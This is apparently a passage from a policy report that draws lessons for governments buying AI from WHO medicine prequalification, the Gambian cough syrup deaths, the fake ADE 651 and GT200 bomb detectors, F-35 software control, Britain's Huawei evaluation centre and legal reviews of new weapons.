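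WHO is not a regulator, so a listed product still needs a national licence almost everywhere. National regulators used to repeat much of WHO's work before granting one. Since 2013 they have been able to avoid this by using the *collaborative registration procedure*. The manufacturer allows WHO to share confidential material, and WHO sends the national regulator the dossier and the full assessment and inspection reports. The regulator confirms that the product is the one WHO assessed, considers local needs, and decides whether to license it. It may decline to use the procedure, but it must give WHO a reason.

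A parallel version covers medicines that a highly rated national regulator has already approved. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities*, the manufacturer must declare any difference between the approved product and the one it wants to sell. The importing regulator aims to decide within 90 working days of receiving all the documents. It still applies its own laws and charges its own fees.

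Regulators need to check that a drug is the same one the first regulator assessed, because a company can sell two versions under one name, made in different factories and with different inactive ingredients. In a pilot of the parallel procedure between 2015 and 2018, regulators blamed most delays on incomplete files and on differences between what the company had sent them and what the first regulator had assessed.

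Rethink Priorities collected figures on how long national decisions take:

| Products and place | Time to a national decision |
|---|---|
| Full national assessment, low- and middle-income countries | About two years, a deliberately low estimate |
| Full national assessment, Kenya, 2022 | 33 months on average |
| National approvals, southern Africa, 2019–2020 | 202 to 890 days, depending on the country |
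| Prequalified generic medicines, southern Africa, 2019–2020 | 45 to 298 days on average, depending on the country |
| Medicines in the collaborative procedure, 2013–2020 | Median of 75 to 119 days |

The comparison somewhat overstates the procedure's benefit, because manufacturers choose which products and countries to use it for, and WHO has already spent up to a year on each product. But the saving for a national regulator with a few assessors is too large for these factors to explain fully.

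Fewer countries use the procedure than these results suggest. About 60 had joined when Rethink Priorities wrote, but only 32 had registered anything through it by July 2021. For vaccines, Mubangizi reports about 20 registrations by 2022 from around 40 submissions, although 80 per cent of those registrations took no more than 90 days. *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026) calls the procedure more cumbersome than its designers intended.

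### How WHO rates regulators

A country that relies on another regulator's assessments needs to know which regulators to trust. Since 2018, WHO has used a standard method, the Global Benchmarking Tool, to rate national regulators on a scale of four *maturity levels*, based on how consistently they license products, inspect factories, test samples and watch for problems after sale. A regulator at level 3 has a stable system that performs all these functions, and one at level 4 has an advanced system that keeps improving. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo report that by October 2025 WHO had placed 19 regulators at level 3 or 4, nine of them in Africa.

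A rating may apply to only one kind of product. According to Mubangizi, in 2022 Nigeria reached level 3 for medicines, while South Africa and Egypt reached it for vaccines.

*WHO Listed Authorities* must meet a higher standard. WHO evaluates their performance as well as their systems, and other countries can use their assessments as a scientific reference. There are 39 of them, from 37 high-income countries.

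WHO relies on these ratings but does not treat them as proof that a particular medicine is good. Under WHO's *PQT/MED reliance on the work of national regulatory agencies* (2025), a medicine approved by a listed authority gets a shortened review, in which WHO reads that authority's unredacted reports and aims to respond within 60 days. WHO's trust grows as it reads the evidence and agrees with it, and after at least five products it considers whether it can stop reading the reports. For a regulator at level 3 or 4, WHO also asks for the complete dossier and allows 120 days, and the regulator must have approved the medicine after reaching that level.

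Ten long-established regulators, including the American, British and European ones, no longer have to send WHO their reports. Their record justifies this exemption, but the US aviation authority's record also justified trust before the 737 MAX. An occasional full review would show whether the regulators still deserved the exemption.

Even excellent regulators can be hard to rely on if they publish too little. A 2021 study cited by Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo found that the American and Canadian regulators did not publish the exact composition of generic medicines or the addresses of the factories. Without these details, a regulator outside the collaborative procedure cannot tell whether the tablets it is assessing are the ones that the American or Canadian regulator approved, and it may have to repeat the review.

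### Who pays for prequalification

Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022–23 that prequalification cost $30–40 million a year. About half of the money came from Unitaid, an international agency that funds work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, a fifth from the Gates Foundation, and about 30 per cent from the manufacturers whose products WHO assesses. In 2023 a manufacturer paid $6,000–25,000 to apply for a medicine and $4,000–20,000 a year to keep it listed. Fees for vaccines were far higher, up to $232,750 for an application and $250,000 a year afterwards.

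In Gujarat, factory auditors paid by the plants they inspected reported false readings. Prequalification avoids what was probably the main cause, because manufacturers cannot replace WHO with a more lenient assessor. Nor does any single company pay enough to have much influence over the programme, since even the highest annual fee is less than 1 per cent of the budget. The annual fee does create a small conflict of interest, because WHO loses the money if it removes a product from the list. This matters most for vaccines, where fees may cover the team's entire cost. The conflict would grow if the programme became self-supporting, as the Gates Foundation eventually wants.

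The objections Rethink Priorities records are about access to medicines, not bias. In 2017 the Access Campaign of Médecins Sans Frontières and other groups warned that WHO's fees could discourage companies from seeking approval for drugs that earn little. WHO says the fees have done no harm, but Rethink Priorities found no independent evaluation of that claim. WHO reduces or waives fees for low-profit products, and in 2022 it waived about $1.5 million for medicines.

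Donors have more influence over which products WHO assesses than over the verdicts. Unitaid restricts its grants to its three diseases, and prequalification covers only about a tenth of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines, so a country that needs a trustworthy blood-pressure tablet gets little help. Donors also have reason to want accurate verdicts, because they spend billions of dollars on prequalified products and would be paying for any that failed.

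A shortage of staff may do more damage than either source of money. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo describe a small permanent team that depends heavily on outside consultants. WHO did not prequalify the first mpox vaccine until September 2024, nearly two years after Europe and North America began using it.

### The Gambian cough syrups

On 21 June 2022, a shipment of children's syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian manufacturer, entered The Gambia. On 26 July, a kidney specialist at the country's only teaching hospital told the health ministry that an alarming number of small children had stopped producing urine. By 12 August, hospitals had reported 37 cases and 30 deaths.

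Nobody yet knew the cause. The ministry asked the American public health agency, the CDC, for help, and worked with WHO to have medicines tested. Doctors had noticed that many of the children had taken paracetamol or promethazine syrup, so the ministry warned the public against paracetamol syrup on 7 September and promethazine syrup on 16 September. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test the medicines, so samples went to Ghana, France and Switzerland. Bastani and colleagues report that four of the 23 medicines tested contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, two toxic industrial chemicals. Maiden had made all four, and they had arrived on 21 June. The ministry suspended imports from the company on 4 October, 105 days after the shipment arrived, and health workers then went from house to house collecting bottles.

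Manufacturers sometimes replace the glycerine or propylene glycol that belongs in syrup with diethylene glycol, a cheaper chemical used in antifreeze and brake fluid. Regulators had known about the danger for 85 years. According to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*, diethylene glycol has caused at least 15 major outbreaks of poisoning since 1937.

The number of children the syrups killed is uncertain. A presidential task force attributed all 70 deaths it counted to them. *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 sick children with 258 others from the same villages. About 59 per cent of the sick children had taken one of the four syrups, against 6 per cent of the others. After adjusting for age and other medicines, the study found that the odds of kidney injury were 9.7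 times higher for children who had taken one. It attributes at least 60 per cent of the cases to the syrups. Some families of the other sick children may have forgotten what they gave them, and doctors looking for kidney failure would also have found cases with ordinary causes.

The syrups had entered the country on very little evidence. The Wire, an Indian news site that obtained the task force's report, reports that the importer, Atlantic Pharmaceuticals, relied on Maiden's manufacturing certificate from the Indian regulator and a single visit to the factory. Atlantic did not look into Maiden's record, although the Indian states of Gujarat and Kerala had publicly reported substandard Maiden products. The pharmacist who cleared the import for Atlantic also worked for the Gambian regulator, and he admitted that he had not checked Maiden's background.

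Gambian law required the regulator to register medicines before import, which would have meant asking for evidence of safety and efficacy. According to Africanews' *Four Indian medicines responsible for 70 child deaths in Gambia* (2023), the inquiry found that the regulator had "listed" the four medicines instead of registering them. Listing recorded only basic details of the product and supplier, in case of a recall.

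The Gambia had already joined the collaborative procedure that relies on highly rated regulators, but it could use the procedure only for medicines that one of those regulators had approved. Prequalification did not cover cough and cold remedies. The importer and the regulator had therefore accepted a certificate about a factory instead of an assessment of the product. A full dossier might not have prevented the deaths either, since a company can list the right solvent in the dossier and use the wrong one. An inspector might have noticed that the factory did not test its ingredients, and a laboratory test of the shipment would almost certainly have found the poison.

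India's government then defended the exporter. Its committee cleared Maiden but never published its report. Health Policy Watch's *The Gambia Mandates Pre-shipment Quality Testing for All Medicines Exported from India* (2023) notes that India found no contamination in samples kept from the exported batches, while the tests WHO commissioned found up to 21.3 per cent diethylene glycol. The Wire's *Global experts' causality assessment confirms Indian cough syrups led to child deaths* quotes a letter in which the head of India's drug regulator told WHO that its warning had no scientific basis. The Gambia could resist this pressure because laboratories outside India had tested the syrups.

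### What The Gambia changed

The government dismissed the regulator's two most senior officials, revoked Atlantic's licence and sued the company. The task force also wanted the government to consider suing the Indian government, but it promised only to "engage" with India.

Since 1 July 2023, every shipment of medicine from India has needed a test certificate before Gambian customs will release it. The exporter requests an inspection from Quntrol Laboratories, a company that the Gambian regulator appointed. Quntrol takes samples from the shipment and sends them to laboratories that the regulator has approved. If the samples pass, the exporter receives the certificate and sends it to the importer. The exporter does not choose who inspects the medicine, and the inspection covers the medicine that is about to be shipped.

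In June 2023 India also began requiring a government laboratory to test all exported syrups. This protects importing countries against careless manufacturers, but less well against an exporting government that wants to defend its industry.

The Gambia opened its own food and medicine laboratory in June 2026 with World Bank funding. President Adama Barrow presented it as the country's answer to the deaths (Manneh, 2026, *AKI outbreak exposes serious weaknesses in country's health system*). The country had previously sent samples to laboratories abroad, including in India, Kanyi reports in the Gambian newspaper The Voice. The Point's *Minister Samateh tours key health infrastructure sites* describes plans to test all incoming medicines and take samples from pharmacies. The laboratory still needs international accreditation, without which an exporter could more easily dispute its results.

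Gambiana's *President Barrow declares end to foreign dependency on drug and food testing* quotes Barrow's promise that the country would no longer "rely solely" on others to verify its medicines. That wording still allows some reliance on others, which the country needs because a laboratory in Brusubi can find poison in a bottle but cannot inspect a factory in Haryana.

### Later contamination cases

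Bittaye and colleagues list contaminated children's medicines later found in Indonesia, Uzbekistan, Cambodia, Iraq, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Cameroon. Uzbekistan reported 18 deaths. These cases show that the Gambian shipment was not an isolated case, and a few also provide evidence on whether particular remedies work.

Routine local testing worked in the Maldives, a country of only about half a million people, with help from two other regulators. In November 2023, the country's food and drug authority found contamination in a Pakistani syrup during an ordinary check, and Australia's stronger regulator confirmed it. Pakistan's regulator, which had the power to close the factory, then inspected it, found more contaminated products and ordered the company to stop making liquid medicines. According to The Express Tribune, 23 batches were affected, but nobody had reported any harm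 to WHO.

Certificates and labels do not protect against a company that lies about who it is. Malta Medicines Authority's *Substandard (contaminated) Syrup Medicines* reproduces a 2023 WHO alert about a syrup whose label named a British manufacturer. Britain's regulator confirmed that no such manufacturer existed. Checks on shipments from India would also miss a syrup that came through another country or was smuggled in.

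When India introduced its export tests, it had no matching rule for syrup sold at home. In October 2025, its regulator told WHO that at least three syrups on the Indian market contained diethylene glycol. *WHO raises alert over DEG-contaminated cough syrups in India* (Eglovitch, 2025) cites a BBC count of at least 20 dead children. India restricted sales of cough syrup in June 2026 (Crítica, *La India restringe la venta de jarabes para la tos*, 2026). About two weeks later, *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026) still described legal loopholes and long delays in holding three manufacturers to account. A test at the border protects the importing country but does little to fix the factory or the regulator responsible for it, so the importer has to keep testing.

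### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Maldives could act quickly because medicines have agreed limits. Under national drug standards, a medicine generally fails if it contains more than about 0.1 per cent diethylene glycol, and the contaminated Gambian samples contained at least ten times that limit. Nobody has agreed what share of dangerous requests a health chatbot must refuse, or in which languages, so a ministry has to set its own pass mark.

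The tests are also inexpensive and decisive. WHO describes a two-stage method in which a laboratory screens samples by thin-layer chromatography, a simple technique that separates the chemicals in a drop of liquid, and confirms suspicious results by gas chromatography. Syrup from a well-mixed tank is much the same in every bottle, so a few bottles can represent thousands. A chatbot's answers, by contrast, vary with the wording of the question, and even after 300 safe answers, one conversation in a hundred could still produce a dangerous one. Detectors are easier to test than chatbots, because an office can measure their error rates in a few weeks on files of known origin.

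Laboratories find diethylene glycol in a syrup only if they test for it, and the usual test for paracetamol content may not reveal what else is in the bottle. AI evaluators likewise find mainly the failures they thought to test for.

After approval, a batch of medicine changes only by ageing, and the manufacturer must tell WHO about relevant changes to how it makes later batches. WHO's targets for a first response range from 45 to 90 days. AI vendors can replace a filter overnight, sometimes for good reasons, as Anthropic did when it strengthened Fable 5's safeguards. Ninety working days is more than four months, and by the time the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a newer version. An AI regulator that copied the medicine timetable would often license models that vendors had stopped selling. It would need to sort changes by seriousness, as the contract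 terms for the ministry's chatbot do.

A pill works in roughly the same way in different countries, but a chatbot that is safe in English can be dangerous in Wolof. Diagnostic tests are a better comparison because their performance can also vary by place. Rethink Priorities traces WHO's work on them partly to the discovery that HIV tests performed worse in Africa than in Europe or America. A foreign approval of such a test may be accurate and still mislead the importer, much like an English-language safety report. The system for relying on other regulators is less developed for diagnostics than for medicines. When Rethink Priorities wrote, the collaborative procedure for diagnostics was only a pilot, and WHO considers national oversight of diagnostics and other medical devices weaker than that of medicines.

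Finally, medicine regulators can rely on other regulators that WHO has examined, publicly rated and, in many cases, worked with for years. AI has a few government institutes, most of which test models by agreement with the vendor and cannot refuse a model a licence. Nobody has rated these institutes on a common scale, and no shared body prequalifies AI products.

### What a health ministry can copy

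If a foreign AI institute has tested the chatbot that a health ministry wants to buy, the ministry can borrow the structure of the collaborative procedure, but not the standards.

The ministry should ask for the institute's full report, not just the public summary. Manufacturers let WHO share their secrets because they want a licence, and a vendor that wants a contract has a similar reason to agree. The ministry would have to promise confidentiality and keep that promise, as medicine regulators do every day. A large vendor may still refuse a small customer, as Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee. The ministry would then have only the summary, which is closer to Maiden's certificate than to a WHO assessment, and should give it less weight.

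The ministry then has to establish that the product in the contract is the same as the one in the report. With a medicine, this means comparing ingredients, factories and packaging, and with a chatbot, the version, filters, standing instructions and tools. The ministry can copy WHO's rule that the applicant must declare every difference, so that the vendor commits itself in writing and the staff know where to look. To prove that the vendor later serves the model it declared, the ministry also needs the contract terms and monthly test questions described earlier.

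If the two versions match, the ministry does not need to repeat the foreign tests. It can spend its time on what the institute left out, which will often be the national languages.

The ministry should make the decision itself and record its reasons, even when it agrees with the institute. A model that is acceptable in a country with plenty of doctors may be too risky where patients have nobody else to ask, or it may be more valuable there for the same reason. Whoever signs the decision should not work for the vendor. The Gambian task force asked for new rules on such conflicts because the law had allowed the regulator's staff to work for importers if they declared it.

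Somebody has to watch for harm after approval. The Gambia did not routinely count cases of kidney failure, and it learned of the outbreak because one specialist noticed an unusual number of children dying and reported it. Harm from a chatbot would be harder to notice, because when a patient takes a wrong dose on its advice, the error looks like the patient's own. Hospitals could ask about chatbot advice whenever they treat an overdose. The ministry could give nurses one place to report dangerous answers, and could keep the conversations for investigators.

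A government also needs an official with the authority to act on early reports. In The Gambia, 43 days passed between a specialist's alert and the first public warning about a syrup. A ministry that controls a chatbot can switch it off in minutes, whereas recalling a syrup can mean collecting bottles from house to house.

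## Accepting imported weapons and security equipment

Most armies buy their most complicated weapons from abroad. They cannot build a fighter aircraft or a guided missile themselves, and the seller will not explain exactly how it works, so they have developed other ways to check that it works. Buyers of AI can copy some of these methods. They can also learn from the mistakes of Iraq and Thailand, which paid tens of millions of dollars for bomb detectors that contained no electronics.

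### What an army checks before it pays

Checking starts with the contract, because a buyer can enforce a promise only if somebody can measure whether it has been kept. A contract that says a device "detects explosives at long range" commits the seller to almost nothing. A better specification would require the device to find 200 grams of TNT in a closed car boot from two metres away, at least 18 times out of 20, when the operator does not know which of several cars contains it.

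During production, inspectors visit the factory because a cracked weld or a badly hardened part can be hidden inside a finished missile. They watch how workers make it, check the manufacturer's measurements and examine the first item off the line in detail. At delivery, the buyer runs acceptance trials, such as test flights or firing a few rounds from each batch of ammunition, and withholds part of the price until the equipment passes.

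Equipment that works at the maker's test range may still fail in the buyer's climate. When six companies competed to sell India a fighter, its air force tried the aircraft in humid Bengaluru, in the desert heat of Jaisalmer, and at Leh, a Himalayan airfield more than 3,000 metres up, where engines produce less power in the thin air. India shortlisted two of the six in 2011. The companies had good reason to cooperate because the order was for 126 aircraft. A country buying eight may be offered only a few days of trials at the manufacturer's airfield.

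### Inspection by the producer's government

Keeping inspectors at a foreign factory for years is expensive, so NATO members inspect factories for one another. Under an agreement called STANAG 4107, a member that buys equipment made in another member state can ask that state's government to inspect production. If Denmark bought an Italian radar, for example, Italian officials could inspect the factory on Denmark's behalf.

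NATO's *Mutual Acceptance of Government Quality Assurance* (2025) allows a buyer to ask another government to inspect equipment at the factory only if the buyer cannot satisfactorily check quality after delivery and factory inspection is essential to deal with a known risk. The inspection is normally free. The inspecting government must warn the buyer at once if serious deficiencies stop the work from going ahead, and must help investigate defects that appear later. It is not liable for those defects, and the manufacturer remains responsible for meeting the contract.

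A companion manual, also from NATO (2025), describes how the two governments divide the work. The buyer lists what might go wrong, such as a safety-critical part failing because of poor heat treatment. The buyer usually knows better how much harm a failure would do, and the inspector knows better how likely the factory is to cause one. They multiply the ratings for harm and likelihood to decide where the inspector should spend time. A buyer that lacks the expertise to name the risks can say so and ask the inspector to look for them, which would suit many relying states.

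Denmark has several reasons to trust Italian officials to find fault with an Italian company. Italy will want the same service when it buys from Denmark, and the two countries' forces may have to fight together using the equipment. The process begins only after the two sides have signed the contract, so an honest report does not lose Italy that sale. The manual also requires trained inspectors and written records that the buyer can demand to see, and it provides a way to settle disputes. But the inspectors do not accept the product for the buyer or certify an aircraft as safe to fly, so Denmark must still run its own trials.

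Countries outside the alliance cannot use the mutual service. Ukraine adopted both documents as military standards in October 2025, but this did not entitle it to inspections. The manual recommends that members use the same process as a basis for separate agreements with non-members, so a non-member can ask for one when it negotiates a purchase. The commitment has exceptions even among members, because the United States and other members ratified the agreement with reservations, according to the American procurement rules in DFARS's *246.406 Foreign governments* (2026).

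A similar arrangement could cover military AI, since government inspectors already visit many defence companies. They could confirm that the vendor tested the version it is delivering and kept the unfavourable results. An inspector trained to examine welds would find it harder to judge whether the tests were any good. NATO's manual requires members to plan for cases where inspectors do not know the techniques a contract involves, and such cases will probably be common with AI.

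### The ADE 651 and the GT200

The ADE 651 and the GT200 were plastic handles with a swinging aerial. Their sellers claimed the aerial would turn towards explosives, drugs or other substances, depending on which card the user inserted. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) reports that the GT200's maker claimed it could detect trillionths of a gram and work from as far as five kilometres away. It had no battery and supposedly ran on the user's static electricity. The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors* reports that Thailand's national science agency found two pieces of plastic, some black paper and no circuits in the GT200.

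James McCormick, a British businessman, sold more than 7,000 of the ADE devices, mostly to Iraq. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in *R v James McCormick* (Hone, 2013), each device cost less than $50 to make and sold for between $2,500 and $30,000. The design came from a failed American gadget for finding lost golf balls. The Mail & Guardian reports that in 2008 Iraq's interior ministry paid $32 million for 800 of them, or $40,000 each, and then ordered another $53 million worth. That average is higher than the highest price in the judge's remarks, so middlemen may have taken a share. *R v McCormick*, a post on the legal blog View from LL2, cites an American inspector general who put Iraq's total spending at $122 million and reported allegations that most of it went back to Iraqi officials as bribes.

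Thailand spent 1.13 billion baht on 1,354 GT200s between 2005 and 2010, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*. Mexico bought more than 940, at roughly $22,000 to $45,000 each.

#### The blind tests

Thailand's government ordered a test of the GT200 only in February 2010, after bombs had got past the device. Testers hid explosives in one of four boxes, and the GT200 found the right box four times in 20, Reuters' *THAILAND* (2010) reports. Guessing would have found it about five times. *UK GT200 distributor found guilty of fraud* (Saiyasombut, 2013) describes a Cambridge University test in which the device located TNT twice in 24 attempts, also worse than chance.

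The Mexican test of October 2011 is the most useful for anyone planning a trial, because the two physicists who ran it, Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, recorded what the operators said as well as the scores. A judge had ordered the test for a drugs case. The sample was more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets, which soldiers had supposedly found in the defendant's house with a GT200. The physicists used eight identical boxes in an empty ballroom. Two army operators chose where to put the boxes and signed a statement that the conditions were suitable.

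One soldier first hid the sample in full view, and the other found it four times out of four. Coin tosses then decided which box the sample went in, and nobody on the search team knew which it was. The operators found it three times in 20, while chance alone would give an average of 2.5. A device that picked the right box even half the time would do this badly in only about one such test in 800.

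The operators said that they were tired, that the stairs had left one of them out of breath, and that an envelope smelling of marijuana might have contaminated the boxes. They also said that the manual recommended using a trained dog as well, and that the device might have been pointing at the next box, although the manual gave an error of two metres and the boxes were at least six metres apart. The signed statement and the four early successes made most of these excuses hard to accept. A ministry testing a detector or a chatbot can likewise ask the vendor to approve the conditions in writing before anyone sees a result.

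The Mexican army had turned down an earlier offer of a scientific test, saying that it had to comply with the contract under which it had bought the devices. Before signing a contract, buyers should therefore check it for any clause that restricts testing.

#### Why officials defended the devices

Some officials may have had corrupt motives, but many users probably believed the device worked. An operator who expects to find something can tilt the handle without noticing, which makes the aerial swing the expected way. Soldiers often searched places where they already suspected a bomb, so they sometimes found one and credited the device.

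Buyers of the GT200 also relied on one another, though hardly any of them had tested it. *Thai army still uses fraudulent bomb-sniffing GT200 device* (Saiyasombut, 2012) reports that Thailand's army chief, Prayuth Chan-ocha, insisted in 2012 that the device was still effective and pointed out that other armed forces used it. Porntip Rojanasunan, who had headed the country's forensic institute, told Thai PBS World that her staff had been reassured that people abroad used the device.

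Some defences of the devices made failure impossible to prove. A press report copied by the blog Sniffex Questions (2010) quotes Porntip as saying that the GT200 was "not a scientific device" and depended partly on the person using it. Iraq's prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, said in 2013 that the ADE 651 worked between 20 and 54 per cent of the time if soldiers used it correctly, according to *A corrupt deal for security wands left Iraq vulnerable to Baghdad* (Salim and Morris, 2016). These percentages can't be interpreted without knowing the number of possible hiding places, because someone guessing between two boxes will be right half the time.

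The GT200 was worse than nothing, though others argued that it was better. Soldiers used it instead of searching, and its readings cast suspicion on innocent people. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010) cites civil rights lawyers who said that about 10 per cent of suspected insurgents arrested in the south since 2007 were detained because of a GT200 reading. Hone could not establish that the ADE 651 had caused any particular death, but he was satisfied that in all probability it had contributed to deaths and injuries.

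McCormick received the maximum sentence of ten years in 2013. Gary Bolton, who sold the GT200, got seven years, according to Sniffex Questions (2015). Thai agencies had accepted 1,354 useless devices even though Thailand had an acceptance procedure. The country's anti-corruption commission found nearly 100 people guilty of disciplinary or criminal offences. Most had sat on the committees that bought the devices or accepted delivery of them, but no top military officer had faced charges.

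Iraq kept using its fake bomb detectors for three years after McCormick's conviction. In July 2016 a van carrying a 250-kilogram bomb reached a Baghdad shopping district, where the explosion killed about 300 people. Infowarrior's *Iraq Finally Bans Fake Bomb Detectors After July 3 Blast*, a copy of an Associated Press story, reports that the van would have passed at least half a dozen checkpoints, most of which probably used the detectors. The prime minister then ordered the security forces to stop using them. His interior minister, who resigned soon afterwards, was still promising a committee to find out whether the detectors worked, according to DW's *Iraqi interior minister quits*.

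### Who controls the F-35's software

A box test can expose a fake detector in a day. A modern fighter jet is harder to check because its manufacturer keeps changing the software after delivery, and most buyers of the American F-35 cannot inspect or replace that software.

Britain, the leading foreign partner in the programme, asked for the aircraft's *source code*, the instructions that programmers write and can read. The United States refused. Britain threatened to leave, and in 2006 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair agreed that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain its aircraft with "operational sovereignty". *Joint Strike Fighter Systems* says the details are classified, but that the United States probably did not hand over the code. Hunt (2025) wrote in *Access denied?* that Britain, Italy and Japan still lacked full access to it.

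Washington offered its partners help with reprogramming instead. The F-35 uses *mission data files* to recognise what its sensors pick up, such as the radar of a particular air-defence system. Jennings (2023) reports that Australia, Britain and Canada have a joint laboratory where they can write and test these files for their own missions. The laboratory is at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to Lockheed Martin's *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership* (2024). The three countries therefore control much of the data their aircraft use to recognise local threats, but they do the work on an American base and cannot change the software that uses the files.

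Other buyers got different terms. The Netherlands has shielded some of its data from the shared network, but TWZ's *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* reports that the reprogramming still takes place in the United States. According to the same article, Israel is the only country known to have won the right to install its own software. Israel can also do major maintenance independently.

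A Dutch defence minister suggested that users could break into the F-35's software as people do with phones. The Aviationist's *No, You Can't Just 'Jailbreak' the F-35* (2026) replies that such an aircraft will almost certainly run only software signed with secret keys, which the buyer does not have. This is an inference from how manufacturers usually design military electronics, because the details are secret. Signed software also protects the buyer, because an enemy cannot easily load a sabotaged version.

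Many Europeans have worried more about a hidden "kill switch". Switzerland's defence ministry said in March 2025 that nobody could block its F-35s remotely and that it needed no one's consent to use them in its defence. Fliegerfaust's *Who controls a fighter that wins by sharing information* argues that the supplier's power comes mainly from controlling updates, cryptographic keys and spare parts. This is persuasive, because a supplier state that can let an aircraft become outdated or unserviceable hardly needs a secret switch. Even a thorough Swiss inspection of the aircraft would not remove that dependence.

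A buyer of military AI will rarely get the source code either. But it may get the right to add its own data, as Australia, Britain and Canada did. It should ask for this before signing, while the vendor still wants the order.

### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain went further with the Chinese company Huawei, which supplied much of its telephone and internet equipment. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, where security-cleared staff could examine the company's source code. Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget. From 2014 a board oversaw the centre. Its chair was the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC (part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ from 2016), and its deputy chair was a Huawei executive. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

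The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* records that the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told British network operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. Some had survived from earlier versions. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state was responsible.

#### Matching the code to the equipment

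The inspectors read source code, but telephone equipment runs a *binary*, the machine instructions that a program called a compiler makes from source code. If Huawei had built its binary from different source code, the inspectors would have been reading the wrong code. They therefore wanted to compile the source code themselves and compare the result with Huawei's binary. The two could differ as long as the inspectors could explain the differences. The board called this *binary equivalence*.

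Huawei's way of building software made the comparison very difficult. Some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same source code. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs, and components with the same version number could differ significantly. The centre could not easily recreate many of these conditions in Banbury. It had managed a repeatable build of one product, but British operators could not install that version because it was incompatible with the rest of their networks.

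The board could therefore give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. It did not know whether the code that the centre had examined was the code in use, or whether a repair in one version had reached the others. The board also pointed out that even if the examined code exactly matched the code in use, it might not be secure. It could give limited assurance only because the centre's work had made the existing defects fairly well understood. Huawei proposed to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering, but had not given the board a detailed plan.

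Matching improved in 2020, when Huawei supplied eight builds that the centre could link to source code, but the overall quality of Huawei's software did not improve, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested that year arrived late, but the board found that this had not affected the work.

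American sanctions caused a larger problem in 2020. They forced the centre to move into a separate company, and the NCSC advised operators to stop buying some Huawei products because new US export rules could make them too hard to check. Britain then decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by 2027. A third country's laws can leave an inspector unable to do its job even when the vendor provides code and funding.

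Few states that rely on vendors' claims could set up a centre like Britain's. Britain had a large market, an intelligence agency to supervise the work, and enough specialists to spend years studying one company.

AI makes it easier in some ways and harder in others to check that installed equipment matches what was tested. A model's weights are data files, so a buyer that holds the equipment can compare a hash of the installed files with a hash of the tested ones. The buyer must do the same for the camera software, filters and settings around the model. But reading an AI system's source code reveals much less than reading Huawei's did, because most of the system's behaviour comes from training, so inspectors would have to rely more on trials.

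### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal review is separate from any technical check. Lawyers ask, for instance, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a military target, whether its effects spread uncontrollably, and whether a treaty bans it.

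The duty to review new weapons also applies to states that buy them. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews says that a buyer cannot simply rely on the vendor's view or another state's evaluation, and should get the information it needs before signing the contract. The vendor has no duties under Article 36, and its government may have joined different treaties, so a weapon can be lawful for the seller's country but unlawful for the buyer's. The United States, for example, reviews new weapons as a matter of policy but has not joined Additional Protocol I or the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

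The seller's legal review of an AI system may also be wrong for the buyer, even if it was correct for a war elsewhere, because local conditions differ. Suppose software treats a person carrying a rifle as a probable fighter. This may be reasonable in a country where few civilians carry rifles. In parts of Yemen or South Sudan, where many herders carry them to protect their animals, the same software could direct attacks at civilians.

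Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers *decision-support* software, which recommends targets or plans but does not fire. A commander who has two minutes to approve a recommendation may follow it almost automatically, so an army would be wise to review such software even if Article 36 does not cover it. In a 2025 submission to the UN secretary-general, the Red Cross insisted that the software should support, not replace, human judgement about the use of force.

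A buyer can still use the seller's review as evidence, just as medicine regulators use one another's reports. It should ask for the tests behind the review, the uses the lawyers considered, and any limits they set. But reviews are often secret, few states are known to have a regular procedure for them, and no outside body checks whether states do them properly.

### Testing imported military AI

Imported military AI is already in use. In 2025 NATO bought Maven, an American system made by Palantir that helps commanders analyse intelligence and choose targets. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) had reported that American soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, and that Maven's accuracy fell sharply in snow. Newer versions may be much better, but the effect of snow is still a good reason for a northern army to ask where and when the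 vendor ran its tests.

Unlike the GT200, target-recognition software usually works to some extent, so a trial with eight boxes is not enough. The army needs to know which objects the software confuses, and under what conditions. It can film its own tanks and trucks alongside local ambulances, water tankers, tractors and buses, in rain, dust and darkness, from the heights at which its drones fly. Some vehicles should be under nets or branches, because an enemy will hide its own. The army should count the number of different vehicles rather than the number of frames, as with voices in a detector trial.

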